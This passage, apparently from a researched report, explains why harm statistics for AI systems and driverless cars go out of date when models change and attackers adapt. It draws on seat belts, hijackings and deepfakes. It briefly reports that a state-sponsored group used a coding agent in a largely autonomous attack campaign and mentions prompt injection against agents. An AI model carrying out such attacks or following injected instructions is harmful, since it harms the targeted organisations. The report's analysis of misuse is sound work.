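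The average use in that window took place *W*/2 months ago, when the rate differed from today's by *dW*/2. This is the error from staleness, and having more users doesn't reduce it. The window also contains about λ*eW* harmful events. Chance moves a count by about its square root, so the estimated rate has a variance of λ/(*eW*). Adding the square of the staleness error to this variance gives the mean squared error:

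mean squared error = *d*²*W*²/4 + λ/(*eW*)

The first term grows with the length of the window and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when *d*²*W*/2 = λ/(*eW*²). The best window is therefore

*W* = (2λ / (*ed*²))^(1/3)

For example, a harm might now occur twice in every million uses of a system with 10 million uses a month, and its rate might have been falling by 0.2 per million each month. Counting in millions of uses, *W* is the cube root of 2 × 2 / (10 × 0.2²), which is the cube root of 10, or about 2.2 months. The next table compares that window with others. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, as a percentage of the current rate.

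| Window | Staleness error | Chance error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 22% | 23% |
| 2.2 months | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| 6 months | 30% | 9% | 31% |
| 12 months | 60% | 6% | 60% |

(The chance errors use today's rate throughout, which slightly understates them for the longer windows.)

A full year of data has the smallest chance error but gives by far the least accurate estimate. Analysts usually report only the statistical margin of error, which would make this estimate look like the most precise one.

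With the best window, the typical error is (√3/2) × (2λ*d*/*e*)^(1/3), the smallest that an average of this kind can achieve. It grows only as the cube root of the drift. If the rate in the example were changing an eighth as fast, the analyst could use 8.6 months of data, but the error would only halve, from 19 to 9 percent. Steady drift is therefore a manageable problem for a harm this common. Extra data also helps less when the rate drifts, since halving the error takes eight times as many uses, compared with four times when the rate is constant.

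The rates of rare harms are much harder to estimate. If the harm were a hundred times rarer and its rate also changed by a tenth of its current value each month, the best window would be ten months long and contain about two events. The typical error would be 87 percent, which makes the estimate almost worthless.

Waymo falls between these cases, with about 11 injury crashes a month. If its injury crash rate were changing by 2 percent a month, the best window would be just under eight months, with a typical error of 13 percent. Because Waymo's pooled rate includes older miles, it overstates the current rate if the cars have been getting safer and understates it if a recent version is worse.

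An analyst who believes the harm rate is drifting steadily can estimate the current rate more accurately by fitting a sloping line to a longer record and taking the line's value at the most recent date. In the chatbot example, a line through 12 months of data would reduce the error to about 15 percent. But this depends on the trend continuing up to the present, and any new release may break it.

### When the rate jumps

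A new release can change the harm rate overnight. Suppose the rate was 2 per million uses until two weeks ago, when a new model tripled it to 6. Most of the uses in a 2.2-month window come from the old model, so the average is about 2.9, less than half the current rate. Having more users wouldn't correct this, because the old model's data would grow in the same proportion.

An analyst who knows the release date can correct for the change by discarding all earlier data. Two weeks of data on the new model would provide about 30 events, enough for a typical error of 18 percent, while one day would provide about two. After a jump in the harm rate, the analyst needs to know which version each event belongs to, so redacting version numbers makes the estimate much less reliable.

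The self-harm estimates show how large the error can be. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the share of bad responses fell in two steps during 2025, from 60 to 8 percent. The first step came in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default (on 7 August, according to the technology news site 9to5Mac). The average for the year was about 33 percent, four times the year-end figure. Even an average over the last six months would have been roughly 20 percent.

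Anyone who used the annual figure in January 2026 to plan for the coming year would have overestimated the number of bad responses per conversation by a factor of four. The assumed percentages are rough, but even with the smaller improvement that OpenAI's clinicians measured, the annual average would have been about one and a half times the year-end rate.

Comparing whole years can also hide a change completely. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise that reverses within the same period. If an update in March made a chatbot's responses much worse and another update fixed them in May, the annual figure might barely move, even though people would have been harmed in between.

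### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

When a new version arrives, an assessor could discard the old version's record or count its miles as if the new version had driven them. Discarding the record wastes evidence if the two versions are nearly the same, but counting all the old miles could hide a serious new fault. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out a compromise for driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

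Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior (a set of probabilities for the possible harm rates) and updates it as evidence arrives. A complete prior is hard to justify when there may be no deaths to learn from, so in the conservative form the assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

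In their example with a single version, the assessor is 90 percent confident before any road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. This confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers have checked thoroughly. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the car has a 0.9 probability of only just meeting that target and is otherwise very slightly worse than a human driver. The assessor can be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers after 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the zero-event bound. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence in the target needs 476 million miles, so the method doesn't always reduce the testing needed.

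Now suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles and the company replaces it with version B. The assessor has confidence φ that B's death rate is no higher than A's. The worst case now consists of three possibilities:

- Both versions just meet the target (probability φ − 0.1).
- Both versions are slightly worse than human drivers (probability 0.1).
- A is almost perfect, but B is slightly worse than human drivers (probability 1 − φ).

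A's clean record is evidence against both versions being bad, since a car as dangerous as a human driver would have had about an even chance of killing someone in 69 million miles. But it is no evidence against A being excellent and B bad, because A would have had a clean record in that case too. Only B's own miles can reduce that doubt. If A has driven *a* miles and B has driven *b* miles without a death, and *h* is the human death rate per mile, the assessor's confidence that B is at least as safe as human drivers is very nearly

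*G* / (*G* + 0.1e^(−*h*(*a*+*b*)) + (1 − φ)e^(−*hb*)), where *G* = (φ − 0.1)e^(−*h*(*a*+*b*)/100)

The table shows how many million clean miles B needs for 95 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues work through the 100, 99 and 80 percent cases with A's record, and give about 170 million miles for the 80 percent case. The other figures follow from the same formula.

| Confidence that B is no worse | Miles B needs without A's record | With A's 69 million miles | Saving |
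|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 | 0 | 69 |
| 99% | 79 | 19 | 60 |
| 95% | 112 | 72 | 40 |
| 90% | 144 | 117 | 28 |
| 80% | 194 | 177 | 17 |

Even a 1 percent doubt that B is at least as safe as A means B needs 19 million miles of new driving. With a 5 percent doubt, B needs slightly more testing than A did. Zhao and colleagues explain this apparent paradox by the assessor's initial beliefs. The assessor started with a strong belief about car A itself, but has only the weaker belief that B is at least as safe as A.

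If the assessor is 80 percent confident that B is no worse than A, B needs at least about 160 million miles of its own, however long A's clean record is. Once A has roughly 360 million clean miles, more of them raise B's requirement, because they make it more plausible that A was exceptionally good and B is not. A's record could be enough by itself only if the assessor was already more than about 95.5 percent confident that B was no worse, which is close to assuming the answer.

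Later work finds that evidence also loses most of its value when the surroundings change but the car doesn't. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through a winter and now has to drive in summer, when 9 percent of the situations it meets are hazardous instead of 14 percent. Given 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count for as much as about 120 in summer. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation applies only to unchanged software. They leave software updates to future work.

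### Can anyone be 99 percent sure of a new model?

Weather and traffic statistics can support the belief that driving is no more dangerous in summer than in winter. It is less clear what evidence would show that a retrained model is no more dangerous than the previous version. With ordinary software, engineers can read the lines that changed and argue that the rest works as before. Retraining can change a learned model's behaviour in any situation, and nobody can tell what changed by inspecting its weights.

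Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, argue that road testing supports a claim about a car's reliability only if the testing used the same version of the software. For learned components, they think relying on data from earlier versions is probably infeasible because people can't explain how the models work.

This seems slightly too strict, because an assessor can have grounds for confidence without understanding the model. If none of a company's past updates had made its system more dangerous, the next one probably wouldn't either. But the table shows how much confidence is necessary. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 updates with no increase in danger to show that fewer than one in 100 makes the system more dangerous. At one major release every nine weeks, that would take more than 50 years. Someone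 would also have to measure the harm rate of every version, which is what we are trying to avoid.

Running the old and new versions side by side is a more practical way to gain confidence. OpenAI advises its customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the results before they switch. This is possible only while both models are available. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of ones they need for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights of its old models for the long term and hopes to make them publicly available again, but researchers can't run them in the meantime.

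A third option is to keep part of the system fixed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system without machine learning, such as one that stops the car safely, could keep the overall failure rate low and fairly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new learned part makes different mistakes, and the safety system may not catch them equally well. This approach is also easier to imagine for cars, where stopping is usually safe and sensors can detect most obstacles, than for chatbots, where a safety filter has to interpret language and so is usually a learned model too.

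Without such grounds, the statistics hold for only one version at a time. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides when a driverless car should intervene to avoid danger. Their results apply only between significant updates or changes in the driving environment, unless someone extends their model to cover such changes. Their examples of a significant update include further training and even a different threshold for raising an alarm. The changes behind the name "chat-latest" would almost certainly count as significant updates by that standard, and the longest gap between them was two months.

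Nine weeks is long enough to measure the rates of some harms. A chatbot with 500 million conversations a day would have 31.5 billion in that time. If every case were recorded, any harm more common than about one in 330 million conversations would produce at least 96 cases, enough to estimate its rate to within 20 percent without older data. In the same period, Waymo would have about 23 injury crashes, which would give a margin of error of roughly 40 percent. Evidence from earlier versions is therefore most valuable for rare harms and small fleets, but these also have the least data for showing that a new version is no worse.

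### What outlasts a version

A comparison between two rates may remain useful after the rates themselves are out of date. Seat belts, for example, kept reducing the risk of death by about the same percentage while the death rate fell. If health conversations with one chatbot cause ten times as much harm as other conversations, the same ratio may well hold for its successor, even if both rates have halved. This is less certain for AI than for seat belts, because the physics of a crash doesn't change, while a developer can train a new model specifically to handle health questions better.

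A known cause of harm can also stay relevant after the measured rate is out of date. Many of the conversations in the well-known suicide cases ran to thousands of messages. Mengesha and colleagues note that models differ in how much their responses deteriorate over long conversations, and that later models deteriorate much less. An old estimate of the problem's size is therefore no use, but anyone who tests a new model now knows to include long conversations. Similarly, Cruise's crash gave every developer of driverless cars a reason to check what their software does when somebody may be trapped under the car.

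The causes of harm that last from one model to the next tend to come from the task or the people involved. Long conversations remain difficult because people in distress keep talking, and prompt injection remains possible as long as agents read web pages that strangers can edit. But the fault in GPT-6 Sol's image encoding disappeared with the fix, and we would learn little about the next model from a list of such bugs.

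The people most at risk change more slowly than the models do. Teenagers appear often in the suicide cases, and in a US survey from spring 2025, 52 percent of teenagers said they regularly used AI companions (chatbots designed for personal conversation), while about 12 percent used them for emotional support. But the suicide cases are known mainly from news reports and lawsuits, which may overrepresent young victims because their deaths attract more attention, so the evidence can't establish how much greater teenagers' risk is. It is still strong enough to justify testing every new model with conversations typical of teenagers.

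Weak institutions may last longest. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that people turn to general chatbots for health advice partly because healthcare organisations have been slow to offer AI tools. Among Americans in the 2025 survey who had used chatbots for health information, about 72 percent had used ChatGPT and only 15 percent had used a product from a healthcare provider. As of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT several times a year, but many of the same people will use each new model and will still lack alternatives.

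## What happens to harm statistics when attackers change their methods?

Harm rates can also go out of date because people who cause harm on purpose change their methods. A fraudster whose method stops working will often look for another. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond to a new defence by switching to other targets, methods, places or tools.

Displacement makes it harder to measure whether a countermeasure worked, which is the last step of the learning cycle. Seat belts hardly change which crashes happen, so records from before and after their introduction describe much the same kind of event. A defence against attackers, however, changes which attacks happen next. If nobody records the new kind of attack, the statistics will show an improvement even if harm has not fallen.

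### An apparent fall of 80 percent

In an invented example, criminals can trick a bank's customers by email or by phone. The bank records every email fraud, but nobody records phone frauds. At first there are 1,000 email frauds a month and no phone frauds. The bank then blocks most of the emails, and recorded frauds fall to 200 a month.

If half of the 800 frauds that no longer happen by email stop altogether and the other half move to the phone, the true total is 200 + 400 = 600 a month. The bank sees a fall of 80 percent, but the real fall is 40 percent.

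More generally, suppose a defence stops a share *b* of the attacks on one route, a share *d* of those attacks move to another route, and each attack there does *s* times as much harm. Then

true reduction in harm = *b*(1 − *ds*)

The table applies this formula to the bank. A negative number means that total harm went up.

| Share of blocked frauds that move | Apparent reduction | True reduction if phone frauds are equally harmful | True reduction if they are twice as harmful |
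|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 20% | −40% |
| All | 80% | 0% | −80% |

The apparent reduction is the same in every row, so the bank could not work out which row applies by collecting more data on email fraud. In the 50 percent case, if the bank began to count phone frauds, its monthly total would jump from 200 to 600 without any increase in crime.

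Recorded figures can also understate a defence's benefit. Some defences deter attacks on targets they don't protect, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Suppose there had already been 500 phone frauds a month, and a fifth of them stopped because the callers thought the bank was now watching everything. If no email fraudsters switched to the phone, the total would fall by 900 a month, more than the 800 the bank recorded.

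### Metal detectors and hijackers

Airport security is probably the best-known case of displacement. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, there were more than 16 aircraft hijackings a quarter worldwide (Sandler 2003, *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*).

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each series from the recent values of all the series, to estimate how much each one shifted when a government introduced a new policy. A study of hijackings alone would have shown only that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings. Because Enders and Sandler included other kinds of attack, they could also detect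 a rise in those.

They found that after the detectors were installed, there were 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds, such as kidnappings, and 7 more assassinations. The increases add up to almost 19 attacks a quarter, which is more than the drop in hijackings, but the full effect also includes a fall in threats and incidents involving diplomats.

Enders and Sandler's explanation comes from economics. Terrorist groups have limited resources, so if one type of attack starts to require more of them, they switch to a similar one. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, point out that hijackings and other hostage-takings can both bring ransoms, the release of prisoners and a lot of media coverage. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*, an article about Enders's work, describes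 the switch to kidnappings and hostage-taking as one-for-one.

The replacement attacks may also have been worse. Kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, so *s* in the formula was probably above 1. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers who had left the protected compounds increased.

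Other studies of airport security agree on the direction of these effects. A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven rigorous evaluations of any counterterrorism measure, five of which dealt with airports. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates such evidence, gives the pooled results as about 6 fewer hijackings and 7 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no statistically significant change in the total. However, four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so together they are weaker evidence than five independent studies would be.

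All these studies compare the years before 1973 with the years after, and terrorism was also changing for many other reasons. The choice of years matters a lot. In the US State Department counts that Sandler reproduces, international terrorist attacks fell by 38 percent between 1972 and 1973, from 558 to 345, but the yearly average was 38 percent higher in 1973 to 1977 than in 1968 to 1972. The fall in hijackings was so large and lasting that the detectors very likely caused most of it. It is less certain how many of the additional kidnappings they caused.

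### Most crime prevention displaces less

Defence can still reduce harm when attackers change their methods. In the formula, a defence fails to reduce harm only if *ds* is at least 1, for example because every blocked attack moves to an equally harmful route. Studies of ordinary crime suggest that this is unusual.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations, 26 percent showed that crime had moved (displacement) and 27 percent showed that the benefits had spread (diffusion of benefits). In the 13 studies where the amounts could be compared, less crime tended to move to nearby places than was prevented.

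The 26 percent measures how often the reviewers found evidence "consistent with" displacement, not how much crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* describes how they coded the data. Many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer, and most couldn't be used to compare displacement with the gains. Evaluators could also find displacement only where they looked for it, so they would probably have missed burglars who moved to a district outside the study or took up online fraud.

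A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, partly answers that objection because it covered measures in larger areas, which offenders would have to travel further to leave. It examined 43 quasi-experimental studies (which compare places or periods without assigning them at random) and also found that displacement was not common.

Many offenders seem to give up when crime becomes harder. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), gives the example of an industrial area that is deserted after closing time. Much crime is concentrated in such places because it is easy there. Once the owners put up fences, good locks and automatic lights, many of the offenders are likely to stop rather than look for another place.

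Hijackers also differed in how easily they could switch to other methods. Some wanted to get to Cuba, so kidnapping would not have served their purpose. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that new hijacking attempts became less likely after metal detectors and police at checkpoints raised the chance of being caught.

Payment card fraud falls somewhere between burglary and terrorism. A chip makes a card very hard to copy, which protects purchases in shops but not purchases made by typing the card number into a website. After banks in Britain and elsewhere introduced chip cards, fraud with copied cards fell and online card fraud grew. Some of that growth probably came from criminals switching methods. But people were also buying much more online, so online fraud would have grown somewhat even if no criminal had switched. Fraud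 as a share of online spending is therefore a better guide than total losses.

AI misuse probably includes both people who give up when a tool blocks them and people who switch to another. Someone who wants to make a fake video of a colleague as a joke may lose interest if an app refuses. A criminal group that lives off investment scams has a strong reason to try another tool, which may take only minutes to set up. Researchers therefore have to estimate the share of misuse that moves elsewhere separately for each kind of misuse, and evidence about burglars is a weak guide to organised fraud.

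### How quickly attackers adapt

The metal detectors worked well for about five years. Hijackings then increased between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers found weapons that the detectors couldn't pick up. Sandler notes that news reports spread such innovations for free, so every other group can soon use what one group discovers. Attackers can therefore learn from earlier successful attacks, which has no parallel in car crashes.

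Attackers can also change their timing. In April 1986, the United States bombed Libya in retaliation for an attack on a Berlin discotheque. Terrorist attacks on US and British targets rose sharply over the next three months and returned to their earlier average within about a year. Sandler suggests that after such a raid, terrorists bring forward attacks they had planned for later, and then need time to replace the resources they used. The raid would therefore seem to have made things worse if an analyst counted only the first three months, and might seem to have worked if the analyst counted only a lull afterwards.

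Digital attacks can change much faster. Malware detectors learn to recognise malicious software from examples. Researchers check whether a detector stays accurate by training it on software from one period and testing it on software from later months. Its accuracy usually falls, because criminals keep writing new malware and altering the old. A test that shuffles samples from all periods together hides this decline, because the detector learns from malware that would not yet have existed in real use.

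When attackers change their methods, a yearly statistic can quickly go out of date. Suppose a new detector catches 95 percent of attacks, and each month attackers replace enough of their methods to cut the share it catches by a twentieth. After a year, it would catch 0.95 × 0.95¹², or about 51 percent. Its average over the year would be a little over 70 percent, so the annual figure would overstate its current performance by about 20 percentage points. If attackers cut the share by a fifth each month instead, the share would halve in about three months.

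The danger from a software flaw can change in a day. When a supplier announces a flaw and publishes the fix, attackers learn where to look, and every customer who hasn't installed the fix is at risk. Security researchers measure the time from disclosure to the first known attack. It can be negative, since attackers sometimes find a flaw before the supplier does. Years without an attack on a program are therefore weak evidence of its safety in the week after someone announces a flaw.

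### Deepfakes after March 2022

Deepfakes, realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI, are a form of AI misuse with a fairly long public record. Abraham and colleagues applied their public health method to 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from March 2017 to September 2025. Reporting delays have averaged only 17 days since 2021, so they were a much smaller problem than for driverless cars.

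But nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so exposure was much harder to measure. Abraham and colleagues turned to GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval. As an index of exposure, they added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They then used a model to predict the number of incidents in each month from this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a trend over time, and looked for dates when the actual number shifted relative to the prediction.

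Abraham and colleagues' main analysis found such a shift in March 2022. Incidents averaged 0.2 to 0.3 a month before it and 6.5 a month afterwards. They report 43 months without a recovery. They contrast this with driverless cars. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its tests, and the number of recorded incidents soon fell back. No company could do the same for deepfakes, because people had already copied the tools thousands of times.

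The increase in recorded incidents is too large to doubt, but its date and meaning are less certain. When Abraham and colleagues varied the half-life of the stars, the shift moved to February 2022. A rerun with the original 24-month half-life put it in September 2021. Dividing the record into shorter periods puts the main jump in January 2023, the year the unadjusted count also rose sharply.

The same finer division casts doubt on the 43 months without recovery. From February to September 2025, incidents averaged 13.2 a month, more than in any earlier period, yet the adjusted risk was back near its long-run average. Under the six-phase rules, those eight months count as "rare, mitigated". Abraham and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of stars, and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the risk had returned to normal. The model's prediction also includes an upward-curving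 trend, so a month can look normal simply because incidents are rising as fast as the trend.

GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure to deliberate harm. Most people who star a tool will never commit fraud with it, and one fraudster can use a single copy to make thousands of videos. The index also leaves out commercial services that clone voices or swap faces. If criminals moved from the eight tools to one of those services, the number of incidents might stay the same while the index counted stars for tools the criminals no longer used.

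Abraham and colleagues also tested whether 22 laws, platform rules and other events had reduced the risk, by comparing the three months before each with the three months after. After TikTok updated its deepfake policy in August 2020, the adjusted risk fell by a statistically significant 1.78 standard deviations. It did not change significantly after the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety from November 2023, or after the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. They conclude that a rule works if it applies at a point offenders have to pass through, such as a large platform, and that broad policies can't reach anonymous users.

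These data barely support that theory, although it is reasonable. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, a three-month window in 2020 would contain less than one incident on average, so the fall after TikTok's rule may be a difference of one or two news stories. In the same test, risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook's December 2019 contest for detecting deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest led people to discover more ways of misusing the technology, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation. The labels that platforms introduced for AI content in 2024 also acted at the point of publication, but they had no significant effect.

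The figures also can't show what people did after TikTok banned their videos. Some may have given up, and others may have posted on a platform that journalists watched less closely.

### Attacks that nobody can count

For a deliberate harm, the most useful measure of exposure is the number of attempts. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes risk builds up through recorded use, whereas attackers don't announce what they are doing and most failed attempts go unreported. They therefore could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake investment scams.

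For cyberattacks, they asked how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees had suffered data breaches from AI-assisted attacks. The best source was the telecoms company Verizon, which collects breach data from investigators, insurers and police forces around the world. The table shows the breaches it recorded in finance and insurance.

| Size of firm | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
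|---|---|---|
| Large | 117 | 50 |
| Unknown | 648 | 892 |
| All sizes | 927 | 1,300 |

Breaches at large firms fell by more than half while the total rose by 40 percent. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations sent Verizon their data. The fall is only 67 breaches, so breaches at firms of unknown size could easily account for it.

These figures also include few failed attacks. About 87 percent of the recorded incidents at large firms were breaches in the first year, and 96 percent in the second. The firms probably deal with most failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators only when data has been stolen. Dividing breaches by recorded incidents would therefore make it seem that nearly every attack succeeds.

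Mengesha and colleagues also could not separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. They assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on financial firms now involve AI in some way. If that is right, "AI-assisted" attacks are no longer a distinct group whose rate anyone could track.

Investment scams at least have consistent complaint records. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024, with losses of $6.57 billion, and about 73,000 in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the true share is probably higher because victims may never learn that a video was fake. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer organisation, so there may be 20 times as many victims as complaints.

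Complaints rose by a factor of about 1.5, but whether scams succeeded more often depends on how many people were exposed to. If attempts doubled, the share that succeeded fell by a quarter. If attempts grew by only 20 percent, that share rose by a quarter. Security organisations report very large increases, such as a 1,300 percent rise in deepfake fraud attempts against call centres in one year, but none of their figures covers investment scams aimed at the US public. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts probably grew faster than losses, perhaps because people are learning to recognise the scams, but they declined to classify the trend on that basis.

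Dividing complaints instead by the number of American adults who use the internet and could come across such a scam, about 249 million, would only reproduce the trend in complaints, because that number hardly changes from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues found the same weakness in their analysis of voice-cloning fraud, which they could classify only by counting everyone who might be a target rather than the people criminals actually approached.

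### What AI developers can see

AI developers can search their own services for misuse, so they see some of the attempts that crime statistics miss. Mengesha and colleagues summarise several years of developers' threat reports. In 2024, OpenAI and Google described attackers who used chatbots for phishing, influence campaigns and debugging malware, mainly to save time. In 2025, Google found the first malware that used a language model while running. That November, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a large campaign against financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies, with very little human involvement.

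Verizon's 2026 report also contains some statistics, based on Anthropic's data on 793 people or groups whose misuse Anthropic had confirmed between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical one had asked for help with about 15 attack techniques, and a few had asked for help with 40 or 50. Verizon concluded that AI was mostly automating well-documented techniques and letting attackers use them on a larger scale. That is somewhat reassuring for defenders, because their knowledge of those techniques remains useful even when figures on how often attackers use them are out of date.

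Each developer sees only the misuse that it detects on its own service, so the number 793 can't measure how common misuse is. The number would rise if Anthropic improved its detection and fall if attackers got better at hiding, even if the amount of misuse stayed the same. The detected attackers are also unlikely to be typical, since careless ones are easier to catch.

Closing accounts creates the same problem as blocking the bank's emails. If a developer bans a group of fraudsters, their activity disappears from its records. The developer can't tell from its own figures whether they stopped or moved to another company's chatbot or to an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers, where no developer can monitor its use.

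Developers could detect some of this displacement by sharing information about the groups they ban, which would show whether a group reappeared on another service. This would miss groups that moved to open-weight models, but surveys of fraud victims would still count the people they defrauded. Victims usually can't tell whether AI was involved, however, so the two kinds of data are more useful together. If detected misuse fell sharply on every major service while surveys found as many victims of deepfake scams as before, displacement would be a more likely explanation than successful prevention.

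## How long does it take to get from a known hazard to a working countermeasure?

Harm can continue for decades even when nobody is working against the countermeasure. Hugh De Haven published his study of falls in 1942, but seat belt use among Americans in front seats didn't reach 90 percent until 2016. Collecting evidence took only part of those 74 years.

### Five stages of delay

Getting from a hazard to control of it takes five stages:

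1. Someone finds the first evidence.
2. Experts accept it.
3. Someone develops a countermeasure that works.
4. A government requires it, or companies and customers choose it.
5. It spreads through everything in use.

The table gives rough dates for five cases. For stability control, "evidence" means evidence from crashes that it works.

| | First evidence | Experts accept it | Working countermeasure | Rule | Nearly everywhere |
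|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts, US | 1942 | 1960s | 1959 | 1968 (fitting), from 1984 (wearing) | 2016 |
| Air bags, US | 1942 | 1980s | 1973 | 1991 | About 2017 |
| Electronic stability control, US | 2003 | 2004 | 1995 | 2007 | About 2030 |
| Asbestos and mesothelioma, UK | 1960 | 1964 | 1970s | 1999 | Not yet |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1922 | 1970s | 1921 | From 1973 | 1996 |

The stages can overlap or come in a different order. When they follow one another in order, their lengths add up, and good harm data mainly shorten the first two. For example, most experts accepted within four years that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Britain then took another 35 years to ban asbestos, so perfect data in 1960 would have saved at most four of those 39 years.

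### Seat belts that nobody wore

Volvo began selling cars with the modern three-point belt in 1959. In 1967 the belt's designer, Nils Bohlin, reported on about 28,000 Swedish crashes and found that nobody wearing the belt had died at speeds below 60 miles per hour. From January 1968, US rules required carmakers to fit belts in new cars.

In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a seat belt. NHTSA had tried to make people wear them by requiring that most new cars in model year 1974 not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement before the end of 1974.

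The Australian state of Victoria made wearing a seat belt compulsory in 1970, but no US state did so until New York in 1984. Many legislators thought the government shouldn't tell adults to protect themselves, and this was a bigger obstacle than a lack of evidence. New Hampshire still had no belt law for adults in 2025.

### Air bags and Standard 208

Standard 208 is the federal rule on protecting people inside a car during a crash. In 1969 the government proposed that the rule require automatic protection, meaning air bags or belts that fasten themselves. Almost 30 years passed before the rule resulted in air bags in every new car.

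| Year | Event | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | A court sends the rule back to NHTSA | The specification for the crash test dummy was too vague |
| 1976 | The transportation secretary replaces the requirement with a trial | He feared that the public would reject air bags as it had rejected the belt interlock |
| 1977 | His successor restores it, starting with model year 1982 | A new administration |
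| 1981 | NHTSA cancels it | Another new administration, and carmakers planned automatic belts that owners could detach |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court overturns the cancellation | NHTSA had not considered requiring air bags alone |
| 1984 | A new rule phases in automatic protection from model year 1987 | A compromise, which would lapse if enough states passed belt laws |
| 1991 | Congress requires air bags | Carmakers had largely stopped resisting |
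| 1997–98 | The requirement covers all new cars, then all new light trucks | The law allowed time to prepare |

By 1983 there had been about 60 official notices about the rule, by the Supreme Court's count. One good side effect of the 1984 compromise was that it gave carmakers a reason to lobby for state seat belt laws, which helped get people to wear the belts they already had.

Better data might have shortened this dispute, but the dispute kept the data from accumulating. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with air bags between 1974 and 1976. If each was driven 10,000 miles a year, together they covered 100 million miles a year. The US road death rate at the time was a little over three per 100 million miles. Nobody could have measured the effect of air bags from so few deaths, and without a requirement, carmakers had little reason to sell more.

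The sceptics were also partly right. In 1977 the government predicted that automatic protection would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags prevented 2,213 in 2012. Many more people were wearing belts by then, which left fewer deaths for air bags to prevent. Early air bags inflated hard enough to kill. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to them, and many of the victims were children. An earlier requirement would probably have saved many lives overall, but it would have put that defect into cars sooner.

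### Stability control and the age of the fleet

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, was adopted much more easily than the air bag. Mercedes-Benz began selling it in 1995, and researchers in Japan and Sweden published the first estimates of its effect from crash records in 2003. A year later NHTSA estimated that it cut single-vehicle crashes by 35 percent for cars and 67 percent for SUVs. In April 2007 the agency required it on all new cars and light trucks by September 2011.

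Carmakers hardly resisted a rule requiring electronic stability control. They had already fitted it to 29 percent of model year 2006 vehicles and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011 even without the rule.

The last stage takes longest. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy roughly 15.5 million new ones a year. If the oldest vehicle always went to the scrapyard first, replacing them all would take

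290 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 19 years

Counting from 2011 gives 2030, but the last unprotected cars will be around for longer because some newer cars crash while some old ones keep running. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, estimates that a new safety feature typically takes about three decades to get from the first models to nearly all registered vehicles. The share of driving that a feature protects rises faster than the share of cars that have it, because people drive new cars more.

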